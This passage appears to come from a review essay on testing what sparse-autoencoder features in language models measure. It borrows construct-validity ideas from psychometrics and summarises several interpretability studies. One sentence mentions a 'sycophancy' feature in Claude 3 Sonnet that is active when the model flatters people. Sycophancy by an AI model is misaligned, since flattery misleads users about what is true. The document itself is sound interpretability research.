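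In the middle-sized SAE, narrower units had taken over most of the cases. Comparing only the first two sizes would have suggested that the general feature was an artefact of a small dictionary. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active units as the largest, so the limit on active units probably caused it, rather than the network.

Their theory also shows why the "blue square" shortcut has limits. The combined unit has only one number to vary, so it can't accurately represent both a strong blue with a faint square and a faint blue with a strong square. Peng and colleagues assume that every activation list is a sum of a few fixed features, that the features occur in all combinations, and that the features' strengths vary freely. Under these assumptions, they prove that no comparable dictionary can rebuild every list exactly with fewer active units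 than the true features require.

Real SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so they can still gain from combining features. The experiments also covered only embedding models, and the internal layers of a text-generating language model may give different results. But the 70% match is hard to explain if the units are entirely products of the chosen dictionary size.

### What each SAE design presupposes

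Some properties of a dictionary follow from the way researchers train the SAE. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that when training balances reconstruction error against the sum of the units' values, the best dictionary never contains a unit that is active only when another is, unless their directions are identical. All labradors are dogs, so "labrador" and "dog" can't both be units in it. Training will tend to split "dog" into separate breeds, or leave a "dog" unit that is inactive for labradors. A missing "dog" unit is therefore not evidence that the network has no feature for dogs.

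The same kind of training favours ever narrower units. Suppose two units, with perpendicular directions of length 1, rebuild some activations by taking the values 3 and 4, which sum to 7. A single unit pointing straight at those activations needs a value of only √(3² + 4²) = 5. With enough units, one of the best solutions is therefore to give every data point its own unit.

This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues' finding that general features can return in larger SAEs. They limited the number of active units instead of penalising the sum of the units' values, and they used at most 131,072 units for about 90 million texts, far fewer than one per text.

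Dorrell checked his condition on a real SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. He found no violations among about 14 million pairs of units on text like the SAE's training data, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a unit for French loan words was active across much of French Wikipedia. A unit's label may therefore hold only for text like the training data, just as a questionnaire may be valid only for people who can read it.

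The encoder's design also brings in assumptions. For example, no choice of weights and bias makes a ReLU unit active at (2, 1, 0.5) but inactive at both (0, 0, 0) and (4, 2, 1). The first point is halfway between the other two, and a weighted sum plus a bias that is positive at the midpoint must be positive at one or both ends. If the network represented mild doubt by the middle point and some other concept by (4, 2, 1), one ReLU unit could not pick out mild doubt.

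In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of problem with artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. They scored units by F1, which is 1 if a unit is active for all of a concept's points and for nothing else. ReLU units reached a score of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never scored above 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate.

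A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of its most active units, which amounts to assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested it on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. It explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active units exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs could use more units for the more complicated clusters.

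The researchers also built an SAE that compares activations with stored examples by distance. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster in their first test. But it assumes that different concepts lie far apart, and they don't claim it is the best design for every purpose.

Choosing an SAE design therefore involves a measurement assumption, as does choosing a one-factor model for a questionnaire. A good fit may partly reflect how flexibly the SAE can impose its assumed structure on the activations, and Korznikov and colleagues found that a good fit doesn't mean the SAE has recovered the true features. A direction that appears under several designs with different assumptions is better evidence of something in the network than one that appears under a single design.

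### Findings that would favour each classification

Every reading is a weighted sum, so evidence about the target must come from how the activations and the model's behaviour change. Suppose doubt in the text is a common cause of the three activations in the earlier example, and the decoder gives its direction correctly. Making a passage more doubtful should then change the activations in the ratio 1.5 : 0.9 : 0.3. This applies VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test to neurons instead of questions.

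Other features affect the same neurons, so the researcher would need passages that differ only in doubt. If only the first neuron responded, the reading would still rise, but the claim that doubt affects all three neurons in those proportions would be false. The claim would gain support if the model's answers about doubt changed together, and if the direction reappeared in SAEs of other sizes and designs.

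Other results would suggest that the network itself uses a weighted sum, which is quite possible because later layers calculate weighted sums of activations. The sum could then have effects in the network, just as a price index affects pensions when the law ties them to it.

If later layers respond only to the sum in the example, then adding 1 to the first activation, 1.5 to the second or 3 to the third should affect the model's output in the same way, because each change raises the sum by 0.6. If the effects differ, the network doesn't use that sum as a unit, though it may use one with other weights. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues, only an intervention can show whether the model uses a plausible way of breaking up its activations.

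The two classifications can both be right if they apply to different things. Doubt in a passage might raise all three activations in the predicted ratio, and later layers might respond only to their sum. Doubt would then be a common cause of the activations, and the quantity the network uses would be a composite of them. If instead the activations didn't change in the predicted ratio, later layers didn't respond to the sum, and doubling the dictionary's size made the unit disappear, the unit would be a summary of some activations, and "the text expresses doubt" would be the wrong name for it.

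## Testing what a feature responds to and what it should ignore

A unit that appears at every dictionary size can still have the wrong label. If the unit labelled "doubt" actually responds to words like "perhaps", it may be a stable part of the network, but its label will mislead anyone who trusts it. Researchers can test the label the way Cronbach and Meehl tested the claim that test X measures anxiety, by working out what else should be true if the label is right.

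### What the label predicts

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's description as a hypothesis. It notes that some descriptions predict what activates the feature, while others predict what it contributes to the model's output. The description "the text expresses doubt" commits a researcher to both kinds of prediction.

| Prediction | Example |
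|---|---|
| Doubtful passages activate the unit | "I'm not sure that's right" |
| Other phrasings and languages do too | "He read the contract a third time and put down the pen"; "Je n'en suis pas si sûr" |
| Near neighbours of doubt don't | A polite request ("Perhaps you could pass the salt"), a plain question, a flat denial, a 30% chance of rain |
| Its activity fits that of other units | It is seldom active together with a unit for confident assertion |
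| Raising it changes the output | The model becomes more likely to describe the writer as unsure |

The near neighbours matter most, because a unit for hedging, politeness or questions could pass many of the other tests.

Some of these predictions depend on what "doubt" means. One of the passages used to choose the label was "she wondered whether the letter was genuine", where the character has doubts but the writer may not. The unit should be inactive there if it stands for the writer's doubt, but active if it stands for anyone's doubt. The label fits both readings, so a researcher needs a longer definition before she can say which result would count against the label. She also has to decide how much each failure matters. A unit that doesn't respond to doubt expressed in French may still be labeled "doubt in English", but one that fires on every polite request shouldn't be labeled "doubt"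 at all.

### Crossing doubt with hedging words

Hedging words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "unsure" are the obvious rival explanation, because doubtful passages are full of them. To separate the two, researchers need doubtful passages without hedging words, like the one about the contract, and confident passages with them, like "There's no maybe about it: she won". Suppose the unit fires on these shares of each group. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

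| | With hedging words | Without hedging words |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 80% | 20% |
| Not doubtful | 70% | 5% |

An ordinary test would take passages as they come and compare the doubtful ones with the rest. If 90% of doubtful passages and 10% of the others contain hedging words, the unit fires on

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of doubtful passages

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 5% = 11.5% of the others

The unit mostly detects hedging words, which raise its firing rate by an average of 62.5 points (60 in doubtful passages and 65 in the others). Doubt raises the rate by an average of only 12.5 points (10 when hedging words are present and 15 when they are absent).

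A unit that responded to hedging words and not to doubt itself could also pass the ordinary test. If it fired on 75% of passages with hedging words and 12.5% of those without, it would fire on about 69% of doubtful passages and 19% of the others.

Even the 12.5 points may not be due to doubt. With 20 passages in each of the four groups, the standard error of that average would be about 8.5 points, so it could easily be chance. With 200 in each group, the standard error would be 2.7 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But the doubtful passages might still contain more question marks, and those could explain the result, because crossing doubt with hedging words rules out only hedging words.

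A good detector of doubt should respond to hedging words while the rest of the passage is still unclear, since they are nine times as common in doubtful passages. If a language model has processed only "Perhaps", a response from the unit is therefore consistent with the label. But by the end of "There's no maybe about it: she won", the model has processed all the words a human reader would use to conclude that the writer has no doubt. Researchers should therefore also check the unit's value at the end of each passage, and use passages where people agree on whether the writer is in doubt.

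### Equally accurate scores with different contents

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explicitly applies construct validity to *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations using labelled examples. Klein first argues that accuracy can't show what a score contains. To adapt the argument to doubt, suppose a score is 1 for doubt plus 0.5 for hedging words. Doubtful passages then score 1 or 1.5 and all others score 0 or 0.5, so the score separates them perfectly, but adding "perhaps" to a passage still changes the score half as much as adding doubt does.

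To find out how much this matters, Klein trained many probes on two language models. Each probe had a target, such as whether a restaurant review praised the service, and a *nuisance*, such as whether it praised the food. In the training examples, target and nuisance agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of texts that differed in the nuisance but not the target. For instance, changing "doesn't work" to "fails" removes a negation from a product review without making the review more positive.

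The table shows how far these edits moved the score, as a fraction of the average gap between the two target classes. It covers only probes that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one.

| Target | What the edit changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
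| Opinion of a product | Use of "I" or "my" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Opinion of a product | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

On Qwen, rewriting what a review said about the food could move a "service" score most of the way from one class to the other. Testing whether a probe responded to service didn't reveal this problem. When Klein edited opinions of the service instead, all the most accurate probes responded strongly, but some hardly reacted to the food edits and others reacted to them almost as much as to the service edits.

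Any edit changes the activations somewhat, so Klein also made *placebo* edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These changed the scores very little. But the placebo edits were smaller than the edits that rewrote opinions of food, so that comparison is less reliable than the others.

The training examples seem to have caused most of the problem. In ordinary product reviews, about two-thirds of favourable and unfavourable reviews alike use words like "I" and "my". The probes relied on these words only when Klein chose training examples in which the words were associated with one opinion. When target and nuisance were unrelated in training, most of the systematic effect disappeared. SAEs might have a similar problem because they train on text in which doubt and hedging words naturally occur together, but Klein didn't test SAE units.

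Klein also suggests choosing, among equally accurate probes, the one that does best on examples where target and nuisance disagree. This generally reduced sensitivity to the nuisance with little loss of accuracy. The invented doubt unit would do very badly on this test, because it fires on 20% of doubtful passages without hedging words and 70% of confident passages with them. But a good result would not be enough to show that a unit tracks doubt, because a score that was high whenever hedging words were absent would separate those two groups perfectly.

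These tests check the predictions in the label's network about near neighbours and, for the restaurant reviews, about the target itself. They don't check predictions about relations to other features or effects on output. They also cover only the neighbours a researcher has thought of, which is why Klein describes passing them as necessary evidence, not construct validity.

### Features for reasoning

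The real units closest to the doubt unit are SAE units that researchers take to represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) required such a unit to be more active on text that contains reasoning, to stay inactive on text that has phrases like "therefore" but no reasoning, and to stay active when someone rewords the reasoning.

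For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 units whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. They found the words that activated each unit most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the units became more active. They then asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining units. It wrote passages without reasoning that might activate a unit, and paraphrases of reasoning that might not. None of the 248 passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

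In the crossed design, confident passages with hedging words correspond to the inserted-word test, and doubtful passages without hedging words correspond to the paraphrase test. Units that looked good on natural text failed on one or both of these groups.

Ma and colleagues suggest that training an SAE to keep few units active contributes to this. In a simplified version of their argument, reasoning text adds 1 to the activations along the direction for a common cue, such as "wait", and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that carry the varied content of the reasoning. The two parts are equally large in total, since 1² = 100 × 0.1². Suppose training reduces every unit's value by 0.2 and sets any negative result to zero. The cue's unit then has a value of 0.8, while the other 100 units fall to zero. Hedging words could have the same advantage over the many other ways of expressing doubt.

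The result is strong evidence against calling these particular units "reasoning features", but the numbers need careful reading. The range of 45–90% includes small increases in activity and uses the strongest effect from several ways of inserting words. In the main experiments, 23–66% of units showed a large effect. The researchers also recorded each unit's highest value anywhere in a passage, so a unit that reacted only briefly to "therefore" still counted as active. The search for counterexamples could run for ten rounds, which shows that a unit makes mistakes but not how often. Few questionnaires would pass a similar test in which someone could keep looking for people whom the questionnaire misclassifies. Ma and colleagues also note that the model may represent reasoning across many units together.

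### Passages that should activate the feature

Researchers who read only the passages that activate a unit miss similar passages that don't activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) look for these failures by measuring *feature sensitivity*, the share of new, similar passages that activate the unit. They showed a language model 15 passages that had activated a unit, asked it for 10 more like them, and ran the new passages through the network.

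The study started with 10,000 units from a very large SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. Excluding units that were active too rarely, or that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples, left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had labels with an automated score of at least 0.9. Most of these well-labelled units responded to most of the new passages, but 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer, and 23 (2%) to a fifth or fewer, so a good label didn't guarantee high sensitivity. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million units, compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000.

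The new passages that failed to activate a unit were probably not just bad imitations of its real examples. People compared 62 of them with the real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the unit. This doesn't show whether the unit detects the intended property unreliably or detects something narrower that people overlook. For example, people might think that "perhaps" and "maybe" express the same thing, while the unit responds only to "perhaps".

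Feature sensitivity covers only one part of the network, the inputs that should activate the unit, and only those that resemble the known examples. If the doubt unit's strongest examples all contain hedging words, the imitations probably will too. The unit fires on 80% of such passages, so its sensitivity would be a respectable score of about 0.8. The test would not reveal that the unit also fires on 70% of confident passages with the same words.

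### Comparing units with human annotations

If people have already marked which examples show a concept, researchers can compare those annotations with a unit's activity. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two image models. They used photographs of birds annotated with attributes such as breast pattern, and everyday scenes annotated with the objects in them. For each concept, they looked for the unit, or combination of up to three units, that best matched the annotations. They allowed combinations because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one unit for stripes and another for bellies.

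A unit could match the annotations because it responds to something else in the pictures, such as a background that often appears behind one kind of bird. The researchers therefore used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute. If a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, the units matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Their score adds the net share of pairs in which each effect occurs, so 40% for the first and 30% for the second would give 0.7 out of a possible 2.

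The two kinds of evidence often, but not always, agreed. For one SAE design, TopK, the match with the bird annotations kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 units, while the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. For the everyday scenes, SAEs with better matches did not generally respond better to edits. A larger dictionary gives researchers more units to choose from, and some will fit the annotations without responding to the attribute itself.

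This approach covers more of the network than feature sensitivity does. The annotations include examples that should not activate a unit, and the edits separate an attribute from what usually accompanies it. Klotz and colleagues also checked that units matched to other attributes stayed stable. But they didn't examine what the image models do with these units, and the approach can test only concepts that someone has annotated. If annotators mark passages for doubt but not for hedging words, the comparison will have the same weakness as the ordinary test.

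### Relations to other features

A label also implies how a unit should relate to other units, but fewer tests check this. *From Stories to Features* (2026) examines whether neighbouring concepts have different directions. It built directions for 1,036 concepts from sets of stories, then rebuilt each direction from separate halves of its stories. For every concept in three models, the distance from its direction to that of the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated error in the direction.

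This is evidence that the directions for, say, "doubt" and "caution" would differ by more than chance, but not that they differ because doubt differs from caution. The stories about doubt might have contained more questions, and a direction for questions would be just as repeatable.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined such confusions by generating sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlling how strongly pairs of these properties were correlated. Most SAE units were informative about only one property, but each property was spread over several units. A classifier generally needed about ten units per property before its accuracy levelled off.

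If doubt is spread over ten units in the same way, one unit that misses some doubtful passages could be like a single question from the GAD-7, informative but incomplete. Researchers would then need to test the ten together. Incompleteness wouldn't explain the main problem with the unit in the crossed example, which is that confident passages activate it. A unit that responds to the right inputs may also fail the predictions about output. When Mueller and colleagues artificially raised the activation of the best unit for one property, other properties of the model's output representation often changed too.

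### Labels that fit many features

A label that implies few predictions is easy for a feature to fit. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that experts had used only 235 different labels for 722 SAE units in two language models. Of these units, 82% shared their label with at least one other, and the experts had labelled 101 of them "plural nouns".

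A label can be accurate for every unit that shares it. Many of the 101 units were in different layers, or even different models, and could all have responded to plural nouns. But the experts noted that some were active in algebra and others in scientific writing, and the label leaves out those differences. The usual scoring method doesn't penalise this, because it tests whether the label predicts one unit's activity, not whether it fits that unit better than its neighbours. *SAEExplainer* (2026) similarly describes labels on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE units, as tending to be broad even for units with very different directions.

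McCann proposes a stricter score. Researchers would pair the labelled unit with others that are often active on the same texts, then collect texts that activate only one unit of each pair. A language model given a good label should be able to identify which texts activate the labelled unit. If "plural nouns" fits both units equally well, the model will be right about half the time. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on real labels. The score would help only if the dictionary contained a suitable unit for comparison. If the doubt unit were the only one that responded to hedging words, comparing it with other units wouldn't expose the mistake.

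Another weakness of explaining a unit from its strongest examples is that those examples can't then count as evidence for the explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues with BERT, an older language model. People looked at the sentences that gave the highest values along a coordinate or direction in the network and said whether they saw a pattern. They saw one in 80% of cases for the network's own coordinates and 82% for directions chosen at random, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. People also described one coordinate in three incompatible ways when the sentences came from three different collections. A confident description may therefore depend as much on the collection of sentences as on the unit.

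Testing the explanation on new passages helps only if they come from a different sort of text. In the invented example, suppose half the new passages express doubt. "Expresses doubt" then correctly predicts whether the unit fires for 81% of them, and "contains hedging words" does so for 86%. Someone who tried only the first explanation would probably be satisfied with it. Passages that express doubt without hedging words, or contain hedging words without expressing doubt, make up only a tenth of the total, so they barely affect either score.

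This is Borsboom's complaint about weak nomological networks, applied to neural-network features. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) defends nomological networks against him, arguing that a construct gets its identity from its role in the network and that his criticism may apply only to the simple networks psychologists have used. That may be right, but it does little to defend most feature labels, whose networks are even simpler. The labels McCann counted averaged three words, and many describe only what a unit responds to. A richer network would need to include what the unit ignores, which units it works with and what it does.

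### Features without a name

Researchers may also find a unit that responds to something people have no word for. They then have no label to derive predictions from and no annotations to compare the unit with, but they can still make predictions from what they have observed.

Suppose a unit is active on "the last train", "the only copy" and "before it melts". A researcher may not have a name for what these phrases share, but she can predict that the unit will respond to "the final ticket" and not to "the next train". She can also change an active passage one word at a time until the unit stops responding, guess where the boundary is, and test the guess on new passages. She needs new passages because she could always invent a rule that fits the old ones.

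Feature sensitivity is useful here because measuring it doesn't require a label for the unit. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that when they gave the language model a machine-written description along with the examples, the new passages it wrote were less likely to activate the unit. They suspect that the descriptions were sometimes too general. Examples can therefore show what a unit responds to better than a label does.

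This works only if people or language models can recognise what counts as similar. If a network used a concept that neither could recognise, two passages might look alike to every judge and still differ in the relevant way. Predictions would then have to come from the network itself. Researchers could measure which other units tend to be active just before or after a given unit in half of their texts, and check whether the pattern holds in the other half. They could also trace the weights that lead from the unit to later layers. If those weights suggest that the unit makes the word "but" more likely, researchers could raise the unit's value and check whether it does, even if nobody can say what the unit stands for.

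## Asking whether the concept exists and drives the feature

Borsboom's definition requires that an attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the readings. A psychologist applying this definition to the GAD-7 knows roughly which attribute to look for, but a researcher with an SAE unit labelled "the text expresses doubt" has at least three candidates, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

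### Three candidates for the attribute

| Attribute | It exists if | It causes the reading if |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt in the text | Passages differ in how much doubt they express | Making a passage more doubtful raises the reading, whichever words do it |
| A doubt variable in the network's computation | The network has a state that tracks doubt and that later layers use | Changing that state alone changes the reading |
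| The concept of doubt, as a capacity | The network can represent doubt, rightly or wrongly, in new passages | Networks with the capacity respond to doubt and networks without it don't |

Texts do express doubt, so for doubt in the text only the causal condition is hard to establish. Because nobody can change the doubt in a passage without changing its words, a researcher has to express doubt in different wordings, as in the crossed design. She can add "perhaps" to "the letter is genuine", then try "the letter is genuine, or so he kept telling himself", and check whether the reading rises by a similar amount each time.

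A network may handle doubtful passages well without having a doubt variable. It might deal with "perhaps", "unsure" and question marks separately and never combine them. If the researcher has a candidate state in an early layer, she can copy its value from a doubtful passage into the network while it processes a confident one, and check whether the feature's reading rises. This test is uninformative if the candidate is a direction in the same activations that the SAE takes as input. The encoder takes a weighted sum of those activations, so arithmetic alone may guarantee a rise, and the test wouldn't show whether the network uses the direction for anything.

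Chalmers suggests that an SAE unit could encode the model's own uncertainty rather than the writer's doubt. "To be, or not to be, that is the" expresses doubt, but a large language model will give nearly all its probability to "question" as the next word. "The winning ticket was definitely number" expresses no doubt, but the model can't reliably predict the number. A unit for the writer's doubt should be active on Hamlet's line and inactive on the ticket sentence, and a unit for the model's uncertainty should do the reverse.

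If a concept is a capacity, it runs into the problem that Borsboom and colleagues raised about intelligence. A network doesn't gain and lose the capacity to represent doubt from one passage to the next, so the capacity can't explain why the unit is active on some passages and not others. Whether the network is exercising the capacity does vary, but that is again a state of the network. To test the capacity itself, the researcher would have to compare networks, or copies of one network saved at different points in training.

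A label may also describe how a model behaves without naming any concept the model has. One unit in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet is labeled "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that sycophancy is more like a character trait, and that a model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. A unit that is active whenever a model hedges its own answers would be similar.

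### Changing the text and changing the network

If someone pushes the needle of a car's fuel gauge to "empty", the driver will look for a petrol station. This shows that the needle affects the driver, but the driver would react the same way if the gauge actually measured oil. To find out whether it measures fuel, someone has to add or remove fuel and watch the needle.

Experiments on features can go in the same two directions:

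doubt in the text → activations → reading

activations → later layers → output

Changing the text and observing the feature's reading gives evidence about Borsboom's causal condition. If researchers instead change the network's activations and observe its output, they learn that a state has effects, but not what it measures. An SAE unit has no effects of its own on the network, because the SAE is a separate model, so researchers "raise" a unit by adding its decoder direction to the network's activations.

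In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers amplified a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet that was activated by passages and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then talked obsessively about the bridge. Only the unit's response to passages and pictures is evidence about what it measures. Chalmers notes that other bridges could activate it too, and researchers would not have learned this from the model's talk about the Golden Gate.

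Evidence about effects still matters for the existence condition when the attribute is something in the network. Chalmers divides the main philosophical principles about what a state represents into principles about *information*, which concern what causes the state, and principles about *use*, which concern what the state then does. Information principles seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use principles handle abstract concepts better but often leave several interpretations open, so philosophers increasingly appeal to both kinds.

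A study of a network trained on the board game Othello had both kinds of evidence. The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations which pieces were on which squares. They also changed the activations so that a probe's output for one square changed from black to white. The network then made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence of a representation than just any change in output, because the moves had to fit one particular change to the board.

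Some interventions that look equally successful have narrow effects. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its advice to people who wanted to see the tower was also to fly to Rome. But according to Chalmers, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed what the model produced after certain words, but it is doubtful that it changed a general belief about where the tower stands.

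### How much the effects of a unit vary

A researcher might expect a unit that stands for one thing to push the model's output the same way each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs of about 65,000 units each. They removed a unit from the SAE's reconstruction in each of many passages where it was active. They recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across passages.

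They distinguished two kinds of unit. *Value-like* units are tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. *Pointer-like* units support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier phrase and copying the word that followed it.

| Units | SAE design | Number analysed | Same direction each time | Some other simple pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
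| Value-like | TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like | Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |
| Pointer-like | All three | 239 | 3 | 3 |

(The last column counts units whose effects differed but mostly stayed within a few directions. The 239 pointer-like cases count a unit again if it appeared in more than one task.)

Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like units had an effect in a consistent direction, but units without one could still matter a great deal. In one task, the model had to learn from examples which label went with which words. Removing nine pointer-like units together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine other units that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy more than removing matched units in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in the combination with the smallest drop, accuracy fell only to 95.7%, compared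 with 98.3% for the matched units.

The units could still measure something despite these results. If a network has a doubt variable, removing it should make "yes" more likely after "Is the writer sure?" and might make "knew" more likely than "wondered" in the middle of a story. The variable would mean the same thing in both places, though its effects on the next word would differ. The nine units clearly affected the task, but that doesn't establish what made them active.

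The study does undermine the habit of raising a unit in a few prompts, seeing the expected words, and concluding that the unit has one meaning and one effect. It is uncertain how far this holds elsewhere, because Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one small model, used at most 64 passages per unit, and had to leave out another 8,750 value-like units with too few usable effects.

### Good scores from partly random SAEs

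Researchers normally can't compare SAE units with the network's true features, because nobody knows what those are. Instead, they score the SAE on reconstruction, labelling, detection and editing, and infer that an SAE with good scores has found something real.

Korznikov and colleagues showed in a test on artificial activations that good reconstruction doesn't justify this inference. They gave every SAE the right number of units and the right target for how many to activate at a time, which nobody can do for a real model. Yet in the easier version of the test, one design (BatchTopK) explained about 67% of the variance but had a unit close to the true direction for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

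On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of SAE whose training they had restricted. In the first, the decoder directions stayed random and the rest was trained. In the second, the encoder weights stayed random. In the third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

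| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one unit | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For detection, the researchers chose the unit that best separated two classes, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews. Guessing would score 0.50. For editing, they transferred unit values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there. This score averages how well the change worked and how well everything else was preserved.

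Labels for the SAE with directions kept near their random starting values also scored nearly as well as those for the fully trained SAE, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90. With random encoder weights, though, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7.

The paper's summary overstates the restricted SAEs' performance when it says they "match" fully trained ones. It uses the best restricted SAE for each measure, but no single one did best on all of them. Across the layers and models tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. In the two other settings, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.50, so similar scores there are hardly informative.

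The most successful restricted SAE was not very random, so it may have learned quite a lot. A direction made of 0.8 times its random start and 0.6 times a real feature at right angles to it would satisfy the limit. Its cosine similarity with the feature would be 0.6, whereas a random direction among 2,304 activations typically has a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 times a real feature, the editing score was still 0.68 and the detection score 0.64.

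A test can support the claim that a unit corresponds to something real only if units that don't would usually fail it. Suppose half of all units correspond to a real variable in the network, and 90% of those pass a test, but so do 80% of the rest. Passing then raises the probability that a unit corresponds to a real variable from 50% to just 53%. The restricted SAEs suggest that standard scores may be tests of this kind. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and say that an SAE that clearly beat the restricted versions would be better evidence.

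The result is much less damaging if the attribute is a property of the text. One label from the restricted SAEs was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The activations depend on the text, so even a random mixture of them may respond to kind words, and it could then satisfy both of Borsboom's conditions for kindness in the text. A random mixture can't support the further claim that the network has a variable for kindness, because a researcher can calculate many mixtures that the network never uses.

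### A feature that cannot be wrong

The Golden Gate Bridge unit is sometimes active on other bridges. If it stands for the Golden Gate, those activations are errors. Someone could instead say that it stands for whatever activates it, but then other bridges are part of its meaning and no activation could count as an error. Operationalists do the same when they define an attribute as whatever a test records.

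A description of this kind can't explain anything either. If "doubt" means whatever activates the doubt unit, then "the unit was active because the passage expressed doubt" means only that something activated the unit.

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they tried to explain representation as carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representation were only this, nothing could misrepresent. But people do mistake steam for smoke, so something besides the present cause must determine what a state represents. It could be what the state correlated with during evolution or training, or how the rest of the system uses it.

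Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for a pattern of activations in a language model to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. She included the third so that representations can help explain why a model succeeds, and misrepresentations why it fails.

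A researcher can test this. Suppose a language model wrongly judges the writer to be in doubt in 100 confident passages. The candidate state is active in 90 of them, and switching it off corrects 80 of the answers, while switching off other equally active states corrects about 5. The errors then seem to come from the state being active when the writer is not in doubt. If the state had been active but the model had answered correctly, the researcher would have less reason to think the model used it to represent doubt.

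But a state for hedging words could produce the same result, if the model identifies doubt by looking for such words. The invented unit in the crossed design might be a poor detector of doubt or a fairly good detector of the words. We can't tell which from training, because doubt and hedging words usually occurred together there. How the model uses the state may help decide. If the state stands for the words, changing it should affect the model's answer to "Does this passage contain a hedging word?" If it stands for doubt, that answer should change little, and the answers about what the writer believes should change a lot. A state that affected both might not definitely stand for either.

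Some philosophers don't think that error belongs among the criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that misrepresentation can help to explain failure but argues that it need not be a criterion for whether something is a representation. Chalmers regards it as a condition that a good theory of representation must meet, more than as something that determines what a state represents. Both views are compatible with using error as a test. A state that represents doubt correctly every time anyone checks should still count as a representation, so the test should require only that the researcher's account of the state specify what a mistake would be.

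### Errors in the reading and errors in the network

When a unit's reading disagrees with the text, either the network has misrepresented the text or the unit has measured the network incorrectly, which is ordinary measurement error. Similarly, a thermometer can be faulty, or it can correctly show a fever that the patient's body developed unnecessarily.

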